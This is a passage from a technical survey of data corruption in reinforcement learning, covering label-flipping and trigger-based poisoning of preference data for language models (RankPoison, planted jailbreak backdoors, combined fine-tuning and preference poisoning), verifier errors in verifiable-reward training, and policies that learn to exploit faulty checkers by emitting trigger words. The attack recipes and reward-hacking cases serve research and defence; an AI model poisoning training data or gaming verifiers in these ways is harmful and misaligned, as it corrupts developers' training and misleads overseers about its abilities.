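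In those experiments, simulated annotators compared short stretches of robot behaviour. Some were unsure about close pairs, some gave too much weight to the last few steps, and some got the clearest pairs wrong. Errors on the clearest pairs did by far the most harm. On HalfCheetah, when the clearest 12.5% of pairs were flipped, ordinary training reached 84% of the return that the true reward would have given. When the clearest 25% were flipped, it reached 9% and the corrected method reached 21%, so the correction helped but most of the return was still lost. Errors on close pairs did much less harm, and ordinary training still reached 79% at the noisiest setting.

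### Contamination of whole comparisons

The broadest of the three models also lets the attacker rewrite the compared behaviours. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) study c-contamination, which they call Huber contamination, in a dataset where each item is two trajectories and a label.

Their learner fits the rewards to all but the worst-fitting fraction $c$ of labels, then repeatedly reselects which labels to leave out and refits until the fit stops improving. It then looks for a policy that does well under every reward function still compatible with the data. The method must be given $c$. Its loss is guaranteed to be at most roughly proportional to $c$ when the data cover the task well, and to $\sqrt{c}$ or $c^{1/4}$ when they cover it less well.

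"Covering the task" requires more of preference data than of data with recorded rewards, because a label contains information only about the difference between two behaviours. If both answers in every pair are equally long, no number of honest labels can show whether people like long answers. The dataset has to include pairs that differ in each feature that matters.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends the model to several agents with different interests. Each comparison has one label per agent and counts as corrupted if the attacker flips at least one of them. The paper measures the damage by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. For $n$ agents, the bound on this gap grows roughly as $nc$ with good coverage and as $n\sqrt{c}$ with weaker coverage. Cumulative corruption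 $\zeta$ can't be used here because it is defined in terms of recorded rewards, which a preference dataset doesn't have.

### Flipping labels or inserting comparisons

How much of a comparison an annotator can falsify depends on how a company collects its data:

| Attacker | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | Labels | Annotator who receives finished pairs |
| Prompt and label | Prompts and labels | Annotator or user who talks to the model and then rates its answers |
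| Full insertion | Prompts, answers and labels | Intruder, or contributor to an open dataset |

Which attacker is most realistic depends on how the preference data are collected. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito et al., 2025) describes the label-only attacker as arguably the most realistic. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu et al., 2023) takes a similar view and criticises earlier attacks in which the annotator also puts a secret trigger into prompts, including the one in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). But Rando and Tramèr modelled their attacker on the way Anthropic collected its 2022 dialogues, where the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers. An attacker who controls both prompts and labels is more realistic for data like these, and also fits the users of a public chatbot with feedback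 buttons. The label-only attacker fits contractors who receive fixed pairs, though there is little evidence that malicious paid annotators exist.

An attacker who controls prompts can use a trigger that appears nowhere else in the data. A label-only attacker must use topics and phrases already in the dataset, where labels from honest annotators counteract the false ones.

An attacker who can add comparisons does not always have an advantage over one who can flip them, because each flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites earlier theory by Nika and colleagues, according to which an attacker who only adds comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset.

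### A label-only attack on answer length

Wang and colleagues tested what an attacker can achieve by changing only the labels. Their attack, RankPoison, is meant to make a model write longer answers, which cost more when customers pay by length, without making it noticeably less safe. They flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public dataset, choosing pairs in which the longer answer had been rejected and flipping the label would disturb the safety training least. They then trained a reward model on the altered dataset and used PPO to train a language model with 7 billion parameters.

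| Labels | Average length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped, random choice | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

Choosing the flips carefully, rather than at random, roughly doubled the increase in length. Wang and colleagues describe the effect on safety as slight, but the share of harmful answers rose by a third. The random flips in the second row, like the chosen ones, came only from pairs in which the longer answer had lost, so every flip favoured length. They therefore don't test independent noise, and truly random flips would probably have lengthened the answers less.

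In a second version, Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions containing a common question word. The model trained on these labels wrote longer answers than the clean model to 70% of questions that began with this word and to 54% of other questions. An attacker who can change only labels can thus create something like a backdoor, but this one was not very selective.

### Calculating the effect of a flip

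On a pair with a gap of 1, an honest label for the better answer pulls the estimate towards that answer with a strength of 0.27. A flipped label pulls it the other way with a strength of 0.73. The flip changes the pull by 1 in total for any gap, because the two strengths are $1-p$ and $p$.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* builds on this for DPO with a log-linear policy, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping a preference label shifts the training gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the current weights are. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training starts and look for a set of flips that adds up to the desired change. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general. Flips between similar answers have little effect, and $K$ flips can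 shift the gradient by at most $2\beta K$, so an attacker cannot produce some policies with only a few flips.

In a test on 50 real comparisons, the researchers picked 7 labels to flip and defined the target policy as the one those flips produced. Both of the paper's search methods then found those 7 labels. The test therefore measures how well the search works, but it gives little evidence of how often attackers with a goal of their own would find a set of flips that achieves it.

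The same arithmetic lets an attacker achieve the same effect by flipping fewer labels. If three pairs differ in a single feature by 1, 1 and 2, flipping the third pair's label has the same effect as flipping the first two. Kusaka and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem that starts from any label-flipping attack and looks for one with fewer flips and the same effect on the reward model. Such an attack is likely to exist when a dataset has many more labels than the reward model has features, because many different sets of flips then have the same total effect.

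Kusaka and colleagues started from RankPoison with 5% of labels flipped and cut the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000. They achieved no reduction on a dataset of fewer than 4,000. The reduced attack was sometimes weaker. On the largest dataset, the smallest of their three models wrote answers 55% longer after the original attack, but only 27% longer after the version with 30% fewer flips. Running the original attack with 30% fewer flips would have been a fairer comparison. The theory assumes fixed features, but the models' features changed during DPO training, which may explain some of the lost effect.

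Defenders can also calculate how much each flip would matter, because the size of its effect does not depend on which answer the label favours. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K, which deletes the $K$ comparisons whose reversal would have the largest effect, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Trim-K does not try to identify which labels are false. A gentler version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

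Trim-K also deletes the most informative honest labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comparisons have an impact of 2 each, the rest have an impact of 0.5, and $K$ is 50. Without a defence, the worst attack shifts the average gradient by 50 × 2/1,000 = 0.1. After trimming, it can shift the gradient by only 50 × 0.5/950 = 0.026, but the paper's formula adds up to 0.125 for the deletions. The guaranteed limit is therefore 0.151, which is worse than the 0.1 without a defence, and under this formula the limit is worse with trimming for any set of impacts. The actual shift from deleting data can be much smaller than the formula allows, so trimming may still help. Yang, Xu and Lai report that it helps most when the attacker concentrates on high-impact pairs.

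### From a poisoned reward model to a poisoned policy

A corrupted reward model does not necessarily produce a corrupted policy. Rando and Tramèr found a large difference between the two in 2023, using Anthropic's harmlessness data and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They simulated an annotator who tries to plant a backdoor by adding a secret trigger to some prompts and then preferring the more harmful answer.

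Without poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test comparisons, whether or not the trigger was present. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, reduced this to 42.5% with the trigger but did not reduce it without the trigger. After PPO, however, the language model responded to the trigger only if about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 conversations, was poisoned. Rando and Tramèr called this "surprisingly robust" and thought such a high rate might be impractical for an attacker.

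This is probably because PPO can reinforce only answers that the model produces. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger once in 10,000 attempts. If training includes 2,000 such prompts and tries each one once, there is only an 18% chance that any harmful answer appears, however highly the reward model would score it. More poisoned prompts give the model more chances to produce one. However, the attack also worked below the 5% threshold, at 3%, if PPO ran through the data twice or if the attacker poisoned only prompts about one harmful topic.

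Rando and Tramèr take the two-pass result as a sign that the poisoned share matters more than the absolute number, since poisoning 3% of the data and training on it twice was less effective than poisoning 5% and training once. But a second pass repeats the same prompts and adds no new ones. A more direct test would keep the number of poisoned comparisons constant while the dataset grew, like the pretraining experiment that found about 250 poisoned documents sufficient.

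PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, covers a wider range of models and attacks on preference data. Some attacks make a model mention a chosen brand or politician, and others make it less helpful or more toxic when a trigger appears. According to Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, the benchmark results showed a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the effect, and models often responded to unseen variations of the trigger. Abbas and colleagues take "log-linear" to mean that a small increase in poison can have a disproportionately large effect. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, as the term often implies, each doubling of the share adds the same amount to the effect. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% would then add as much as going from 5% to 10%, so the first few false comparisons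 would have the largest effect.

### Whether policy training removes the poison

Later work partly supports the idea that policy training removes the effect of small amounts of poisoned data, but only for PPO and only if the attacker has no access to earlier stages of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoning at combinations of training stages on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker could poison the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, as well as the preference data used afterwards.

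Each attack had little effect alone when PPO was the final stage. Poisoned fine-tuning data created a backdoor, but PPO with clean preferences reduced its success rate to nearly zero. Poisoning 5% of the preference data after clean fine-tuning also had almost no effect, although the paper is unclear about which model this result comes from. Together, the two attacks largely succeeded on the bigger models but not on the smallest. This fits the explanation based on exploration. If poisoned fine-tuning raises the frequency of harmful answers from one in 10,000 to one in ten, 2,000 prompts produce about 200 harmful answers that PPO can reinforce.

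Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned data in fine-tuning, for simplicity, which may explain why a 5% share was enough for them but not for Sanderson and colleagues. They state that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, so the two papers still disagree on this point, possibly because of differences in models or PPO settings.

DPO offers much less protection. It trains on the harmful answers in the dataset directly, so the model doesn't have to come up with them first. These are the success rates on the smallest model, with the number of false records estimated from the sizes of the two datasets:

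| Poisoned share of fine-tuning refusals | Poisoned share of preference pairs | False records | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

When 2% of the preference pairs were poisoned and the fine-tuning data were clean, the success rate was also 100%. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed budget between the stages. They calculate the budget by adding the percentages together, but the fine-tuning percentage is of only 4,500 examples in which the model refuses a request, while the preference percentage is of about 42,500 pairs. The successful split in the third row uses about 30% fewer poisoned records than the attack on preferences alone, so their case for splitting is stronger than they say. The last row, which they describe as a larger budget, contains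 fewer poisoned records than the third.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a planted behaviour if that behaviour earns a high reward. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned only the fine-tuning stage, so that the model occasionally sent a question to an outside server, which returned correct answers. The model did this at most 0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning, and on 40% to 98% of the training tasks after reinforcement learning on clean data. The rewards did not come from human preferences, but the same could happen with a reward model if annotators like what the planted behaviour produces.

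## Modelling errors from automatic answer checkers

Developers now train many language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer, runs generated code on tests, or uses another model to judge the answer, and the result becomes the reward, usually 1 or 0. A faulty verifier corrupts some of these rewards without anyone editing a stored dataset. Because the policy generates new answers throughout training, the errors that occur depend on what it generates.

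### False positives, false negatives and wrong references

A verifier's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it rewards, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it fails to reward. The corruption rate $c$ depends on both rates and on how often the policy is right. If the FPR is 10% and the FNR is 30%, a policy that is right half of the time gets the wrong reward for 20% of its answers. If the policy improves until it is right 90% of the time, that share rises to 28%, although the verifier has not changed.

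Checkers differ in whether they tend to reject right answers or accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used for the same task accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Rule-based checkers often reject right answers because of formatting, for example when the reference is "1/2" and the answer is "0.5". Tests for code tend to accept wrong programs because they try only a few inputs.

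*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find verifier errors without human judges, by rewriting reference answers. A verifier that rejects a rewrite with the same meaning has produced a false negative, and one that accepts a rewrite with a different meaning has produced a false positive. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites, so the error rate depends on a checker's configuration as well as on the program.

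If the reference answer to a question is wrong, even a flawless checker will reject every right answer and accept that one wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat this as a separate kind of noise from checker errors, and consider it more persistent because engineers can often fix a checker.

### The index J

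Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier by

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

This is the probability that a right answer earns a reward minus the probability that a wrong one does.

| FPR | FNR | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 70% | 10% | 0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | −0.1 |

The sign determines whether training makes right or wrong answers more common. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual method, the model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. In the first row of the table, right answers score above average, so they become more common. In the second row, wrong answers score above average, so more training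 makes the model worse.

If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the recorded rewards, Rad and colleagues derive for the simplest case

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

$p$ falls towards zero if $J$ is positive and rises towards 1 if $J$ is negative. Noise that leaves $J$ positive therefore changes the speed of learning but not its end point. Symmetric flips at rate $c$ give $J = 1-2c$, the same factor by which random flips in human labels shrink preferences.

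Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long when $J$ is 0.5. This is roughly right while the model still gets many answers wrong, but the delay grows as the model improves. With the rates in the first row, learning runs at 61% of its clean speed when half of the answers are wrong, and at 13% when 1% are wrong. By then, clean rewards hardly vary, so GRPO magnifies the few remaining differences. False negatives keep $\sigma$ large, which weakens this magnification.

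To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. These are the shares of new problems that the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs:

| $J$ | FPR | FNR | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
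| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, but none of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one within the 1,410 training steps, so the prediction that they eventually would remains untested. The prediction also fails in theory if training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as it often does. The penalty then holds the model back more when the signal is weaker, so the final accuracy depends on $J$.

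False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$ of 0.3. Rad and colleagues say this supports their result on late training, but that result predicts the opposite, because errors vanish faster with only false positives than with only false negatives. Their equation does explain the difference early in training. If 87% of answers are wrong, $\sigma$ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning is faster with only false negatives.

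### What the index assumes

The result assumes that the verifier misjudges each answer independently, with one error rate for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, and that both rates are the same for every question and style of answer. The rates may change during training, but the direction of learning then depends on the current $J$, not a value measured at the start. The model must also answer the question correctly occasionally, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reinforce.

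Wrong references break these assumptions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one popular wrong answer 30% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the remaining 30%. If the reference is the popular wrong answer, the checker rejects all right answers and accepts half of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.5 for this question. If 10% of the questions are like this and the rest have correct references, $J$ over the whole dataset is 0.85. Despite this high overall value, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer on a tenth of the questions.

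### Two papers that seem to disagree

In March 2026, Zhu and Kang concluded that noisy data is "destructive". A month later came the opposite message from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. The two teams added very different errors:

| | Zhu and Kang | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Maths problems | Short Python programs |
| Main model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3 8B |
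| Error | One of the model's own wrong answers becomes the reference | Every test result for a group of 16 answers is inverted |
| When the question comes up again | Same error | New random draw |
| Change at 10% noise | −1.5 points | −0.6 points |
| Change at 50% noise | −3.1 to −7.3 points | −53.5 points |
| Change at 100% noise | −9.8 points | Not tested |

The changes are relative to training on clean rewards. Zhu and Kang measured accuracy on maths benchmarks. Their range at 50% noise covers five modified training methods, none of which consistently beat ordinary GRPO on the same noisy data. Plesner and colleagues measured the average share of tests passed, with a small penalty for answers that contained no code. Their model scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training on clean rewards. With noise, it scored 0.884 at 20%, 0.870 at 30%, 0.806 at 40% and 0.355 at 50%. The runs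 at 50% varied widely.

At 10%, the two results are compatible. At 50%, the paper with the reassuring title reports a much larger loss, because inverting half of the groups makes $J$ zero on every question, whereas replacing half of the references leaves rewards correct on the other half of the questions. The titles therefore exaggerate the disagreement. "Good enough" is also a generous description of the Python results. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it reflects only variation between training runs, all tested on the same 90 problems.

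Inverting the rewards of a whole group is a mild form of noise for GRPO. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all receive the same false reward, and because GRPO compares answers only within the group, the model learns nothing from them. If the verifier instead has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each answer, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 wrong answers earns a reward and is reinforced. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, inversion reinforces the wrong ones, but at rates below 50%, correctly rewarded groups outnumber inverted ones. The experiments fit this account. At 10% noise, the best scores were 0.891 and 0.893 when the whole group shared the error, and 0.864 and 0.854 when errors differed between answers, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. Some of these figures come from only two runs.

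Wrong references like Zhu and Kang's are harder to average out because the same false answer earns the reward each time. They are also easy for the model to find because it produced them. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on the false references than on the true ones, and its answers became less varied. A correction method designed for noisy verifiers did not help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true noise rates, because it assumes that errors do not depend on the question.

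Real annotation errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and had to correct 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the kind of noise, which probably explains most of it. They also describe a maths experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise, so the difference in subject cannot be the whole explanation. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study at a 30% flip rate, where $J$ is still 0.4, so the model matters too. A decisive test would apply both kinds of noise to the same model and questions at the same rate.

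The index $J$ does not fully explain these results either. Zhu and Kang also tried random numbers as references, and these did more damage than references taken from the model's own mistakes, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its level before training. Yet $J$ is close to zero for random numbers, because almost no answer matches them, and clearly negative for the model's own mistakes. The random references may have done more damage because GRPO gives a very large weight to a reward that only one answer in a group receives, so a few accidental matches could have steered the training.

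Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model's best score was 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion, it was 0.704, lower than the model's 0.817 when 40% of the groups were inverted at random. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the small judge was wrong in a larger share of the cases it accepted. Each judge was tested in only one run, and the judges differed in more than one way. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about using random flips to predict what a real judge will do.

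### Learning from random rewards

A reward that ignores the answer has a $J$ of zero, so training on it should not improve the model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that it can still raise scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, 29.1 from correct ones, and 24.1 from reference answers that were supposed to be wrong. Zhu and Kang later found that 16.4% of those reference answers were right or had to be excluded as doubtful. After they removed these, training gave about the same result as rewarding the model only for putting its final answer in a box.

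The gain from random rewards needs a different explanation, and Shao and colleagues suggest clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of each piece of text. With a limit of 20%, text with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but text at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, so clipping never restricts its rise. Clipping can therefore favour habits that the model already has. This model often reasons by writing program code without running it, and random rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families.

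*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both contamination and clipping as explanations. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it finds the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains, and it reports gains in other models, which it attributes to those models being strong.

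The newest evidence also counts against contamination as the only cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and saved versions of one OLMo model from different stages of its original training. Given the same answers with the same random rewards, a later version gained 13.7 points on average and an earlier one 2.9, so the effect depends on what the model has already learned. However, the most striking results are the best of many runs. With answers from the earlier version, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but by only 4.5 points on average.

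The cause is still unresolved, but a high score after training with a corrupted verifier may reflect abilities the model already had. Similarly, robots can learn to walk from false rewards when the dataset mostly shows walking. Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is a particularly poor choice for measuring tolerance to noise.

### Errors that come together

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. Real errors are often correlated. In one study they cite, errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though some of this may reflect the difficulty of the question. With that correlation, 8,000 judgements on 1,000 questions estimate the error rate about as precisely as 1,700 independent ones would. Adding judges helps less than one might hope. Nine leading language models together provided only about as much information as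 two independent votes.

Correlated errors largely cancel in GRPO when they affect a whole group of answers, as the Python experiment shows. They are dangerous when they affect all answers in a certain style, because the model can adopt that style. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning down, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to stagnation or collapse. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

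### When the policy finds the error

Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase. At first, 5% of wrong answers and almost no right answers contain it, and the verifier rejects 10% of right answers. $J$, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is about 0.85. But an answer with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while a right answer without it gets 0.9 on average, so training favours the phrase. Once every answer contains it, all answers get the same reward, $J$ is zero and learning stops.

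Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this kind of failure on sums with decimal numbers. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models learned to open with the word and mostly still calculated properly, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write imitation program code with an invented result. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. The results differ because each word comes with a different style of answer, and rewarding a style whose answers are worse than average makes the model unlearn the task.

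The error rate at the start did not predict the damage. In another test, the verifier accepted answers within a set distance of the true value, and the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Egashira and colleagues then accepted errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, which halved the range of accepted errors but made the outcome worse. False negatives were less harmful, even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese and the other inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language, and both then learned to calculate.

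An exploited checker error resembles adversarial corruption, though nobody intends it. The benchmark adversary for robot data searches for the false values that do the most damage. With a faulty checker, the training process searches for answers that earn an undeserved reward, and repeats them. Because training selects for reward rather than harm, the damage can be mild, as with "Certainly". Training can also miss an error, because the policy must first produce the trigger by chance. In one test that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

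The c-contamination model limits how much the adversary can corrupt, but a verifier's false positives can start near zero and grow to cover almost every wrong answer. A limit on the corruption rate therefore describes these errors poorly. To model them, an experimenter has to specify which answers the verifier misjudges and let the policy train against it. Flipping a fixed share of rewards leaves out the feedback that causes training to collapse.

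The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody has tampered with. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which the judge, a language model, tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Occasional checks by a reliable verifier can help. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step was enough when learning had only stalled, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required one at every second step.

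## Testing and reporting a claim of robustness

Unlike a verifier's errors, the errors in a stored dataset do not depend on what the policy does during training. The experimenter can therefore prepare the corrupted files in advance, give every learner the same ones, and test the trained policies in the clean environment. Making the comparison fair is harder, because robust methods often rely on information that the owner of a corrupted dataset would not have.

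### Running the test

Experimenters should generate the corrupted files from fixed random seeds and publish the seeds or the files. Pandian and Baheri use one fixed seed for the corruption, so all their learners train on the same false records. But one seed gives only one corrupted dataset per test. Their five training seeds show how much a result varies between training runs, but not how much it depends on which records happened to be false.

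Using several files per test solves this, and comparing the learners file by file also gives a more precise result. Suppose learner A scores 62, 35, 51 and 44 on four files, and learner B scores 58, 30, 48 and 38. Each learner's scores have a standard deviation of 11 or 12 points, which would hide a small difference in the averages, but A leads by 3 to 6 points on every file.

A test should also include each learner's score on the clean data. Another run on the corrupted data with the false records removed, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, shows how much of the harm comes from losing true data. A paper should report both the score under corruption and the share of the clean score that the learner keeps, since either can mislead alone. In Yang and colleagues' tests with random corruption, behaviour cloning loses 0.4% of its clean performance and Robust IQL loses 17%, yet Robust IQL scores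 more than twice as high.

Behaviour cloning can also help check the corruption code. It uses only states and actions, so false rewards or next states should leave its score unchanged. If the score drops, the code has probably altered something else.

A test should vary the rate $c$ and the scale $m$ separately, because either can have unexpected effects. When Yang and colleagues doubled the scale of random noise in the states, Robust IQL's score on Walker2d rose from 28.4 to 50.3, and plain IQL's score on Hopper rose from 52.0 to 69.7. Larger errors may be easier for a network to tell apart from true states. EDAC was already very sensitive to false states, rewards or next states at a rate of 10%, so a test that starts at 30% would miss the point at which it fails.

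Each part of the record needs its own test, as does the mixture, and this takes a lot of computing. Yang and colleagues timed a full training run of Robust IQL at nearly eight hours. Testing three robots on four parts plus a mixture, with random and adversarial versions of each and four seeds, takes 120 runs, or about 38 days on one machine, for a single rate and scale of corruption. A smaller team could reasonably test fewer robots, but should then limit its claims to those robots.

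### Settings that depend on the answer

Robust IQL has three main settings: the number of Q-networks, the quantile of their estimates, and the threshold $\delta$ of the Huber loss. Yang and colleagues searched two values of the first, three of the second and four of the third, which makes 24 combinations. These are the ones they used for Hopper, in that order:

| False part | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
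|---|---|---|
| States | 3, 0.25, 0.1 | 5, 0.25, 1.0 |
| Actions | 5, 0.25, 0.1 | 5, 0.25, 1.0 |
| Rewards | 3, 0.25, 1.0 | 5, 0.25, 0.1 |
| Next states | 5, 0.5, 1.0 | 5, 0.5, 1.0 |

To choose from this table, a user would have to know which part of the data is corrupted and whether an adversary chose the changes. The 12 random tests across the three robots use nine different combinations. In nine of the 12 cases, the combination is different when an adversary corrupts the same part of the data.

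Yang and colleagues say that they searched for the settings with the best results, but not how they measured "best". The obvious measure is the score in the clean environment, which the paper reports for every policy. Someone with a corrupted dataset and no simulator could not compute that score. The baseline, plain IQL, did not benefit from such a search, because its two main settings stayed the same throughout.

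Picking the best of 24 settings also inflates its score if the reported score comes from the same runs used to pick it. Suppose all 24 settings were equally good, and each setting's average over four seeds had a typical error of 5 points. The best one would then look almost 10 points better than it is. Real settings differ in quality, so this example doesn't estimate the bias in Robust IQL's scores.

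Yang and colleagues could have run a fairer test by using one default setting throughout. In a separate study with all four parts corrupted at once, they found that five networks, a quantile of 0.1 and a threshold of 1.0 worked best or nearly best. A user who knows nothing about the corruption could adopt this combination, but they used it in none of the 12 random tests and only four of the 12 adversarial ones. They also mention that a version of Robust IQL with a random (Gaussian) policy needs less tuning than the deterministic version in the main results.

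When Xu and Chen reran both learners with random noise in the states, plain IQL averaged 34.7 over the three robots, close to the original 33.5. Robust IQL averaged 33.5, compared with 39.4 in the original, mostly because it scored 44.1 on Hopper instead of 62.4. Under adversarial state corruption, Robust IQL scored 41.9 on Walker2d instead of 70.0, though it still beat plain IQL. Different settings, different corrupted files or chance could explain Robust IQL's lower scores.

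An experimenter can choose settings honestly by tuning on two robots and reporting results on the third, or by fixing one combination for all tests. Tuning on a held-out part of the corrupted data is riskier, because a setting that predicts false records well will score well. If a method needs separate tuning for each attack, the paper should also report how it performs with the wrong settings.

Some methods, such as the preference learner of Mandal and colleagues, require the corruption rate $c$ as an input. This is legitimate, since no learner can adapt perfectly to an unknown $c$, but the experiment should include cases where the user guesses wrong, for example 10% when the true rate is 30%.

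### What a clean reference set is worth

Some methods require a sample of data that someone has checked. This is often realistic, since engineers may have supervised the first weeks of a robot's operation. The sample is useful even without these methods, so in a fair comparison every learner has access to it. The simplest baseline is a policy cloned from the checked sample alone.

Pandian and Baheri omit this comparison. They first train a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability $d$ that a trajectory comes from the reference set rather than the main dataset. The trajectory's weight is $d/(1-d)$, kept between 0.001 and 2, so a trajectory with $d$ = 0.6 has weight 1.5 and one with $d$ = 0.1 has weight 0.11. They then use these weights to train the policy to copy the actions in the main dataset. They claim "near-optimal performance even at high contamination ratios" in the abstract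 and report results for 20% to 100% of trajectories corrupted.

The reference set takes 20% of the expert trajectories, which is a large share. If a dataset has 1,000 trajectories, 200 go into the reference set and 800 remain. At 80% contamination, only 160 of those 800 are clean, fewer than the reference set contains. Cloning the 200 reference trajectories directly might work just as well. The other learners in the comparison (ordinary cloning and two offline methods, BCQ and BRAC) do not use a reference set.

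The meaning of "expert" is also unclear, because the paper names D4RL's medium datasets. If the reference set came from expert data and the main dataset from medium data, the discriminator could learn to separate good robot control from mediocre control, regardless of whether the data was corrupted. The theory assumes that the reference set and the clean part of the main dataset come from the same distribution.

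### Where the theory stops

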